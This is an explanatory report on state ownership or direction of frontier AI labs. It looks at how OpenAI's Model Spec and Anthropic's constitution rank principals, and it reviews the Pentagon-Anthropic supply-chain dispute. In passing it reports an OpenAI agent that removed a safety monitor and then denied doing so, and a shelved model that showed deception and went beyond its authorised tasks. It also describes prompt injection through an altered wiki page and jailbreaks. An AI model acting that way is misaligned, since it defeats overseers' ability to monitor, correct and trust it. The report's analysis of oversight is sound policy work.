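# Whose Instructions a State-Owned Frontier AI Model Should Obey

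## State control of AI labs and the question of whom the model obeys

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of them and decide what the models will help with, whose instructions they follow and when they decline. If a government came to own or direct one of these companies, it would make those decisions instead. Someone would then have to write down whose orders the state-owned model follows, whose orders take priority, and when it must refuse.

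Such a document is usually called a specification. It sets out how a model should behave, and the developer trains and tests the model against it. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Much of a specification covers tone, honesty and dangerous subjects. A shorter part identifies and ranks the model's principals, the people or bodies whose instructions the model should follow. If a company builds a customer-service tool on a model, both the company and the customers who use the tool are principals. A web page that the model reads is not a principal, even if someone has hidden an instruction in it.

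The order of authority ranks whose instructions the model follows when they conflict. (OpenAI calls it the "chain of command", which could be confused with the military term.) If a company has told the model to discuss only the company's products and a customer asks for tax advice, the order of authority determines whose instruction the model follows. Root rules rank above both, and no instruction given while the model is in use can override them.

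### How a specification reaches a model

Developers have to train a model to follow the rules in its specification. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which training sets. Developers first train the model to predict text and then train it further on conduct. They show it examples of good answers, have people or other models grade its attempts against the specification, and adjust the weights to make well-graded answers more likely. Some also train the model on the specification's wording so that it can reason from the text in new cases. Developers teach the order of authority the same way, with examples in which two principals disagree and the graders reward the answer that follows the higher one.

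A second route is the system message, a block of text that whoever deploys the model places before each conversation, generally out of the user's sight. It might tell the model that it works for a hospital's billing office and must not give medical advice. The deployer can rewrite it in a minute, and the change applies from the next conversation, while a change to training needs the developer's staff and computers. But the model follows a system message only as far as it has been trained to. If a developer has trained a model to refuse help with mass surveillance, a system message permitting such help should not, in most cases, be enough to make the model provide it.

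Developers then test the model on cases where the specification implies a right answer, including attempts to trick it, and respond to failures with more training or a later release. The model still never matches the specification perfectly, so the specification only describes what the developer is aiming for. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", inputs that get a released model to ignore its training, and a reported jailbreak prompted the US government's export directive of June 2026.

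A government that wants a model to behave differently can change three things. It can change who may use the model and for what. It can change the instructions the model receives, or the standing of those who write them. Or it can change the training, and with it the specification and the weights.

### Forms of state control, from weak to strong

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes nationalisation as a continuum with formal seizure at its far end, though public debate tends to treat it as a yes-or-no matter. It forecasts that Washington would first seek visibility into what the labs are building, then set conditions on release, then draw the labs into classified work, and would consider a takeover only if all that failed or a crisis struck. These measures differ a good deal in how much they affect the model itself.

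A government that buys access to a model can negotiate the contract like any large customer. The terms mostly govern which agencies can use the model, on which networks, and for which purposes. The government can also instruct the model through its own system messages, but these rank below whatever the developer has trained into the model. The developer controls training unless the contract pays for a special version. This division of control leaves room for disputes, such as the public one in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

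**Review before release.** On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body for AI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after public release. Under these agreements, developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but it also means that a lab can keep two versions of one model, one much more likely to comply with requests, and that officials may already be working with that version.

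The main legal text on review, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed a month later. President Trump signed it as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It calls for a classified process to measure the hacking ability of AI models, and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which ones count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to pick those partners. A separate clause rules out reading the order as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. On its face, the order gives the government no power over the specification.

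How the resulting framework works in practice is harder to judge. The White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, but had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) confirms that the framework is voluntary, but several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access and constant consultation around big launches (Cairo Review). If a company needs a reviewer's goodwill, the reviewer can ask for changes to a model even without the legal power to order them, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

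(Federal documents since the autumn may use another name for the technology. On 29 September Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". The legal definition stayed the same for the time being, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains, so the change of name by itself moves no authority over any model.)

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. The models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and businesses and government users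 in allied countries lost access without warning.

The government's reasons remain partly unclear. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 but gave no specifics, and the company maintained that the problem was limited. Public reporting cited by the Cairo Review suggests that Amazon's cloud division had alerted Washington. The restriction was temporary. By 19 June, Trump had told Axios (2026) that he had perhaps seen Anthropic as a threat a week earlier but no longer did.

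An order of this kind affects only the use of a model. The Commerce Department did not have to change Anthropic's specification or the models' weights, and the models would have ranked their principals as before if anyone had been able to use them. Even so, for a few days the order was a more drastic intervention than most changes to the specification would have been. A government that can cut off access to a model can also bargain over the terms for restoring it, and that may be the more lasting effect.

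**Minority stakes.** The precedent for the US government taking stakes in AI companies is its stake in the chipmaker Intel. The Trump administration took 10% of Intel in 2025 and announced an investment of about $10 billion; by May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, Reuters reported in the Malay Mail (2026). When a reporter aboard Air Force One asked Trump on 5 June about doing the same with AI companies, he said he had spoken with all of them about concepts in which "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, compared the remark with the case for public ownership that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had made days before.

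In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for each leading AI company to give 5% of its equity to US sovereign funds (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. In an interview TIME published on 1 October, Trump said no to nationalising the labs, but when the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

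A holder of 5% of ordinary shares cannot write a company's model specification, and Trump's remarks in June were about the public sharing in the profits. A stake that came with a board seat or a veto could give the government a say in the specification. Even a stake without those powers changes the government's interests. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values 2% of a $3 trillion company at $60 billion and notes that such a holding gives the state a financial reason to help the company grow. The same state would also be reviewing and buying the company's models.

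**Compulsory production orders.** The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a US president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made milder use of the Act, requiring developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. The Cairo Review lists priority orders among the tools officials might use if a lab refused to allow certain uses. An order to serve the armed forces first with a model the company already sells would affect only how the model is used, but an order to supply a version that no longer refuses particular tasks would affect how it is trained. It is far from clear that the Act, which was written with factories in mind, authorizes the second kind of order.

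A state that fully owns an AI lab appoints the executives who approve the model's specification, employs the people who train the model and controls the machines they train it on. It can therefore control the model's use, instructions and training. Most support for full ownership comes from outside government. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argued on 2 November for seizing the AI companies and paying their owners almost nothing, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had made the opposite case in June. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, which the Cairo Review reads as contingency planning.

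A government can also direct an AI lab it doesn't own. According to the same article, China's government has less need to seize its AI labs because it can already steer them through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels. A private lab that takes direction from officials on its model's specification raises the same problem as a state-owned one.

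### A minister, a general and a judge

Suppose that a government owns a lab and has installed its model across the state. The model's hastily written specification begins its order of authority with the line "obey the government." After a bombing, the army uses the model to search phone-location records, and the model receives three messages in one afternoon. The defence minister tells it to send the ministry the names of everyone who was near the site. The general in charge of the operation tells it to send names to nobody outside headquarters, because a leak would warn the suspects. A judge, acting on a complaint from people whose phones are in the records, orders it to stop the search and leave the records unchanged until a hearing.

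All three hold public office and can claim to speak for the state, so the instruction "obey the government" leaves unclear which of them the model should follow.

The obvious rules for choosing whom to obey all have problems. Rank would put the minister above the general, but the judge is outside that hierarchy. Following the latest message would give control of the model to whoever writes last. Obeying the law seems better, but the minister's lawyers could reply that the court has no jurisdiction over military intelligence, leaving the model with two official readings of the law. The model also has to verify that the judge's message came from the judge.

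When managers at a private developer disagree, the chief executive and board can usually settle the dispute and tell the model's trainers what they decided. But constitutional states deliberately divide authority so that courts can stop ministers and ministers can overrule generals. A specification that treats "the government" as a single principal leaves out these divisions, which benefits whoever controls the model's inputs.

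Three separate questions lie inside the example, and an answer to one does not supply the others.

The question of who may instruct the model concerns everyday commands. An answer has to specify which offices may give instructions, on what subjects, how they must prove their identity, and who prevails when they disagree. A good answer might let a general direct a search, give a minister authority over the search's purpose, and let a court order it halted.

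Rules about whose instructions a model obeys are only as secure as the rules about who can change them. Suppose the specification ranks the judge above the minister. After losing in court, the minister asks the director of the state-owned lab for a new ranking, and a retrained model is running by the end of the month. The judge's next order would then have no effect, and nothing in the messages would show why. The forms of state control differ most on this point, since the June export directive gave Washington no control over the text of Anthropic's specification, while full ownership would give it control over all of it.

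A model that refuses an instruction could decline and give its reasons, do only the undisputed part of the task, stop work until the three officials have settled the matter, or report the conflict to a fourth office. None of these options is neutral. If the model halts the search, the judge gets what she asked for, but the general loses hours that may matter. Objecting while continuing to search would deny the complainants the protection the court meant to give them. And a model that chooses for itself which outside body to alert is using discretion that someone should have granted it first.

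## OpenAI's Model Spec with a government in the top place

A government that needed an order of authority quickly could copy the one in OpenAI's Model Spec. The text is in the public domain, and few public documents rank a model's principals in as much detail. The 27 October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) sorts every instruction a model might receive into one of six ranked levels. An edition dated 29 October 2026 keeps that ranking, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a running copy of the company's announcements, lists no later one.

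OpenAI wrote these rules for a private company with paying customers. Those customers cannot rewrite the Spec, but a minister in a government that owned the lab might be able to.

### Six levels and a filter

Root rules rank highest. They come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and most are prohibitions. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI describes them as keeping the model from contributing to catastrophic risks, physically harming people, breaking laws or undermining the ranking. The company keeps them few because it expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, and a rule that nobody can override has to suit everyone who uses the model.

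The system level holds rules that OpenAI wants to vary, for example by product or by the user's age. Only OpenAI can supply them, either in the Spec or in a system message. OpenAI uses "system message" more narrowly than the rest of the industry does. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models writes "developer messages", which rank one level lower, and it may not know that a system message outranks them.

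Users, the people who type requests into the finished product, rank below developers. Guidelines rank below users and are defaults that a request can override without mentioning them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

The lowest level is text with no authority: web pages, files, tool outputs, quoted passages and the model's own earlier messages. A model may learn from such text but should not obey it unless a principal has told it to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to follow the security steps on a company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page, and one step now switches off two-factor authentication. The model should ask the user before it goes on.

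The model first gathers every instruction that might apply to a request, from the Spec and from the plain text of the system, developer and user messages. Each instruction has the same level of authority as the section or message that contains it. The model then follows them all except those that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level instruction, those that a later message at the same level has replaced, and those that look like mistakes, such as a sentence with a missing "not".

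Two features of this procedure are important for a state. The software around the model labels each message as system, developer or user, so a message's authority depends on the channel it comes through and hardly at all on who wrote it. A user who claims to be the head of OpenAI still has only a user's authority. The model also should not let a lower-ranked message change how it interprets a higher-ranked rule. OpenAI's list of arguments to disregard includes shouted commands, warnings that thousands will die, and clever readings of the Spec that would require compliance.

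If two root rules conflict, the 2025 edition has the model default to inaction. That works well for prohibitions, because a model that does nothing usually breaks none of them. But states also impose duties. A court may order an agency to hand over a file by noon, and a grid operator must keep the power on. If a state wrote such duties into its root rules, inaction could itself breach them.

### What OpenAI changed by October 2026

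Until September 2025, the highest level in the Model Spec's ranking was called "platform" and had the same authority as system messages. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company then renamed it "root" and moved it above the system level. Mowshowitz had observed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier edition, that whoever holds the platform level can change the other rules. Under the old arrangement, a minister with access to system messages would have had the same authority as the highest rules in the document, but the minister would now need a new edition of the Spec to change those rules.

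OpenAI made smaller revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, largely about teenage users, and a larger one in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October revision as a reorganisation around five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped most of its rules on style and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

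The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and concluded that the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged and that the document remains the only source of root rules. But OpenAI now describes the purpose of those rules differently, with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and protecting the hierarchy, and more on preventing the exposure of private personal information and violations of applicable laws. Privacy and legal compliance would both come up constantly in government work.

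The duty to limit side effects, such as deleted files or emails sent to the wrong people, moved from root to user level. Anyone giving instructions can therefore explicitly set it aside, although Mowshowitz passes on an assessment by Claude Opus that users could already do about as much. Under a related rule that stayed at root level, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. GPT also should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step.

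KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes a new rule that preferences the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. So a state model that has worked for a minister for months should not act on a guess about what she would want when that conflicts with the written rules. Under a new section on human oversight, GPT should stay open to correction, make its errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that GPT should flag evidence of compromised oversight and its own disagreements with decisions.

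### A state owner at each level

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says it writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, while developers and users direct the work inside those boundaries. A state owner would take over OpenAI's role. The table below lists the offices most likely to fill the other roles.

| Level | Who supplies it at OpenAI | Who might supply it in a state-owned lab | Does it bind a minister typing as a user? |
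|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and its detailed policies | The office that approves new editions | Yes |
| System | OpenAI | The lab's managers, or a ministry directing them | Yes |
| Developer | Businesses building on the model | Agencies and military commands building their own tools | Yes |
| User | People using the product | Officials, soldiers and the public | No, a later message replaces an earlier one |
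| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults | The office that approves new editions | No |
| No authority | Web pages, files, tool output | The same, and any official letter the model merely reads | No |

A minister using a government tool built on the model is a user, so she ranks below the junior official who wrote the tool's developer message. Similarly, her position does not by itself entitle her to open a taxpayer's file at a tax office. A state would have to decide which offices may write instructions at which level, and a copied Spec would contain no rules on this.

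A later message replaces an earlier one at the same level, so a defence ministry and an interior ministry that can both write system messages could keep cancelling each other's instructions.

The judge from the earlier example fares worst. Her order to stop the search of phone-location records would probably reach the model as a scanned letter or an email, which carries no authority. In October 2025 OpenAI allowed that a model may sometimes treat tool output as having implicit authority, but only where this fits what the user wants, and the general running the search does not want it stopped. The order could still count as information, because if root rules forbid the model to break the law, a genuine court order is strong evidence that continuing the search would break it. But the judge would then depend on the model's reading of the law, which is a much weaker position than being able to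 give it an instruction it must follow.

### One instruction by two routes

The defence minister in the same example wanted the names of everyone who had been near the site of a bombing. When she types that request into the army's search tool, it is a user instruction. The general's developer message forbids giving names to anyone outside headquarters, so the model discards her request as soon as it compares the two and tells her that it cannot help.

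The minister then has the state-owned lab put the same sentence into a system message. It now outranks the general's restriction, so the model discards the restriction, but the root rules still apply. A list of everyone whose phone was in a district on a given afternoon exposes private information about people who are mostly not suspected of anything, and it may be illegal, depending on the country. If the model has learned its root rules well, it refuses. Neither a claim that lives are at stake nor an opinion from the minister's lawyers should change how the model reads the rule.

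(A strict reading of the privacy rule might stop the general's search too. OpenAI wrote its rules for the general public, and an army or a police force has lawful work that they fit badly. A government could therefore have an honest reason to want its own edition.)

In the second route, the minister first directs the lab to issue a new edition in which the rule on private information has an exception for requests from a security minister. Some weeks later, a model retrained on that edition replaces the old one. The minister then types her original sentence into a channel that the new edition assigns to her, and the model gives her the names because no higher rule conflicts with her request.

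Nothing in the old edition protects against this. Under the 2025 text, the model should pursue only goals that follow from the version it was trained on and ignore previous, later or alternative versions. This helps against a minister who pastes an unreleased edition into the conversation, because the model should treat it as just another message. But once the model is retrained on a new edition, the same clause makes it disregard the old rule that used to stop her. Under the new section on oversight, a model should also accept correction, so the most it could do about its own retraining is state its disagreement.

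The same clause bars the model from acting as an enforcer of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. OpenAI had good reason to write this, since a model that reports its users to the police because of a misunderstanding could do a lot of damage. In a state-owned lab, it means the model can refuse an order but cannot report it to a court or a parliament.

The rule about clashes is one small obstacle for the minister. If she only adds a root rule, such as "supply any data a security minister asks for", it conflicts with the existing prohibition, and the model should then do nothing. To get the names, she has to delete the prohibition or write an exception into it. If both editions are public, anyone who compares them would see the change.

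OpenAI states that the public version of the Model Spec may leave out details, although it describes that version as fully consistent with what it intends. Some commitments in the Spec are also not instructions to the model. In the overview, OpenAI promises that its models will never be used for mass surveillance or persecution, and Mowshowitz found these red lines unchanged in 2026. But OpenAI wrote the overview mainly for human readers. After a takeover, this would be the previous owner's promise, and the new owner could keep or drop it.

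At OpenAI, people slow such changes down. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose an edit, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a broad group from across its departments approves the final version. The company argues that published rules constrain change because every change has to be explicit. The argument is plausible for a firm whose staff can resign and whose customers can leave, but weaker for a lab whose only important customer is its owner. Anything that bound the owner would have to be outside the Spec, in statute or in the lab's governance.

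A minister could also avoid the need for a new edition in two ways. First, she could ask for a "rail free" model, which can produce restricted content. OpenAI notes that such models are very useful for safety testing, and its requirement to comply with the Spec applies to the models it deploys publicly. A state-owned lab would presumably have rail-free models too. Second, her government could change the law. A root rule against violating "applicable laws" restrains a private company from outside, but a government with a majority in parliament can legalise the search, and the rule will then permit it without any change in wording.

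### Claude's principals and the word "legitimate"

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude ranks three kinds of principal, with Anthropic first, operators (the businesses that build on Claude) second and users third. The ranking is looser than OpenAI's. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. Claude may refuse Anthropic if it asks for something seriously unethical, and should doubt any unverified claim that a message comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as concerned with character and virtue. He thinks the Spec's October 2026 edition, if anything, increased the difference.

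OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own initiative. It argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. An elected government in the top place could fairly use the same argument to object to a model that overrules it based on values a company chose. But there is also a case against obedience, because a model trained to follow the ranking whatever it thinks of the result would be just as obedient to a government that had stopped holding elections.

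Anthropic's answer relies partly on legitimacy. If Claude's principals disagree about safety, such as whether to pause or retrain it, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic's reason is that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that it has any special wisdom. Claude must not undermine "legitimate" oversight, which excludes, for example, control by someone who has stolen the model's weights or unauthorised training by someone inside the company. If Claude has strong evidence of such a case, it should withdraw its help and become passive, but it still should not deceive anyone, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining and shutdown.

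The final authority in OpenAI's ranking is therefore a document, while in Anthropic's it is a process that belongs to a particular company. A change of owner affects Anthropic's ranking more directly, and the effect depends on how the change happens.

If a government buys Anthropic with the agreement of the board, payment to the shareholders and approval from regulators, the company's official processes continue under a new owner. Anthropic's reason for having the last word would then apply to the state, because the law would make the state responsible for the model. If the lab keeps its name, the constitution would not need rewording. A lawful purchase makes the owner legitimate, but it does not settle whether each later order is. Anthropic separately forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. A government that bought the lab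 properly could, a year later, fail all of Anthropic's tests for such control, which are whether the power was won by a fair process, whether it remains answerable to courts and elections, and whether its holders act openly.

In this case, the company remains private, but a government issues a compulsory order for, say, a version of the model that no longer refuses certain military tasks. The company's lawyers object, but its managers comply while they wait for a court to rule. The order passes through Anthropic's official processes, so the letter of the constitution authorises the retraining, though officials may have coerced those processes. If the court later rules that the government had no power to give the order, the model will already have been in service for months. Lawyers would probably describe the instruction as provisionally legitimate, but the constitution gives Claude no clear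 way to treat it as such.

A legislature can pass a statute that takes over a company and sets the price. Even if the owners call the price derisory and sue, the new management would hold office under a law. Soldiers who seize a data centre without any legal basis are in nearly the same position as a thief who has stolen the weights, and Claude should stop helping them. But Claude also should not resist retraining, so its refusal would last only until they had retrained it. That might take weeks, a delay that could matter in a coup.

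In all three cases the model has to determine what has happened from its training data, which ends at some date, and whatever text people give it. The new owner controls most of that text. Someone who wants a lawfully owned model to stop working can also send it a forged report of a coup. Anthropic asks for strong evidence partly to keep such forgeries from working, but a higher standard of evidence could also let a real usurper go unnoticed for longer.

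### How well models keep to a ranking

All of the above assumes that a model does what its developer trained it to do. Wallace, Xiao, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI tested a ranking of this kind in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They generated training conversations in which a lower-ranked message either fitted with a higher-ranked one or contradicted it. They trained the model to follow both messages when they were compatible, and to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one when they conflicted. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Its robustness rose by up to 63% on their main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that they had left out of the training. The retrained model also refused some harmless requests.

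That experiment showed that developers can teach a model to follow a ranking, and that the model will also follow it in some new situations. But most of the conflicts it tested were simple, with an honest instruction from a higher-ranked source and an attack from a lower-ranked one. In the dispute between the minister and the general, both officials may be acting in good faith.

Zhang, Sleight, Peng and colleagues (2025) came nearer to that situation in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated scenarios in which a model must favour one reasonable value over another, such as business results or fairness to customers. They gave these to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and measured how far the answers diverged. The answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. They also checked five OpenAI models' answers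 against the Model Spec and found that frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios where models disagreed most.

According to the study, models split where a specification contradicts itself or leaves room for interpretation. The results fit this explanation, but models from different companies also differ in their training and are not all supposed to follow the same document. The OpenAI comparison is better evidence because those models shared a specification. The finding is discouraging for a state because "protect national security" and "respect the rights of citizens" are the kind of paired values the researchers used, and a root rule that names both without ranking them would leave the choice between them to training.

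OpenAI now regularly runs its own test of how well models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the test's scenarios, which cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI interprets the results as real and broad improvement from one model to the next, with a small part of the gain coming from grading older models against newer rules. The test can identify a rule that a model has failed to learn, but it has so few examples for each rule that it cannot reveal much about unusual conflicts between several rules.

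OpenAI also accepts that the gap will not close completely. Training can lag behind a new edition, since OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Models can also learn the wrong lesson by accident, and training cannot cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new setting. When it released the October 2026 edition, OpenAI repeated that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed the week before that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

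A month earlier, OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model missed the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A model that goes beyond its authorised tasks is a problem for any order of authority, because it can do something else even when the right official has given the right instruction.

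OpenAI was able to wait, and Releasebot lists a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The managers who held the model back answered to a company that wanted a safe product and had others to sell in the meantime. In a state-owned lab, the owner would make that decision, and the ministry asking for the model might also have to approve the delay.

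## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over lawful use

Anthropic, a private company, did not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which kill without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove both limits through an any-lawful-use contract term, which lets a government use a model for every purpose the law allows, whatever the developer's own policy. When Anthropic refused, the government labelled the company a national security risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it could do so.

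### Where the two limits were

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the Pentagon's policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

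Both exclusions were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the policy on a model it had delivered. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If an analyst had tried to break the policy, the only obstacle would have been any tendency to refuse that Claude had learned in training.

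In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable for public-health work. The refusals came from the model or the safeguards around it, so rewording a contract would not have stopped them.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

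Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI changes what surveillance is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

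Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because using the Act would imply that the company was essential to national security, while the designation would imply that it was a danger.

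Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic.

The formal determination followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memorandum from Michael dated 2 March. Michael complained that Anthropic wanted to restrict the Pentagon beyond what the law required, had asked for an approval role in operations, and had turned hostile in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record link this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told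 the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed him that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

### One label under two statutes

Hegseth had invoked two statutes, and Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under one of them. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

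| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson) |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Any person who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
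| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge blocks the government's measures | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In March Judge Lin's main concern was how far the government had gone. Her *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* notes that Trump's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from designing its website with Claude, and that Hegseth's would have barred a company from defence work because its customer-service chatbot ran on Claude. She blocked both orders and the supply chain risk designation, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The government's lawyers had already retreated considerably. They told the court that a contractor could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even to write software for a national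 security system if it had a general licence, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

In April, the Washington judges compared the harm on each side without deciding whether the designation was legal. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of military purchasing during an active conflict. The judges also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, and much of the September ruling depended on the answer.

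In her August ruling, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and the Fifth by penalising the company without prior notice. She also held that the 2010 statute covers covert acts such as sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term.

She did not believe the government's stated reasons either. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. A week later he dropped the claim, and the government argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government was also talking to Anthropic about using Mythos in sensitive work, which would make little sense if it suspected the company of sabotage.

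In September, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that motive does not matter under the 2018 Act. CCIA, a technology trade association that strongly criticises the decision, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and that the Pentagon will need new versions because it cannot use systems "trapped in amber". On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

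Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

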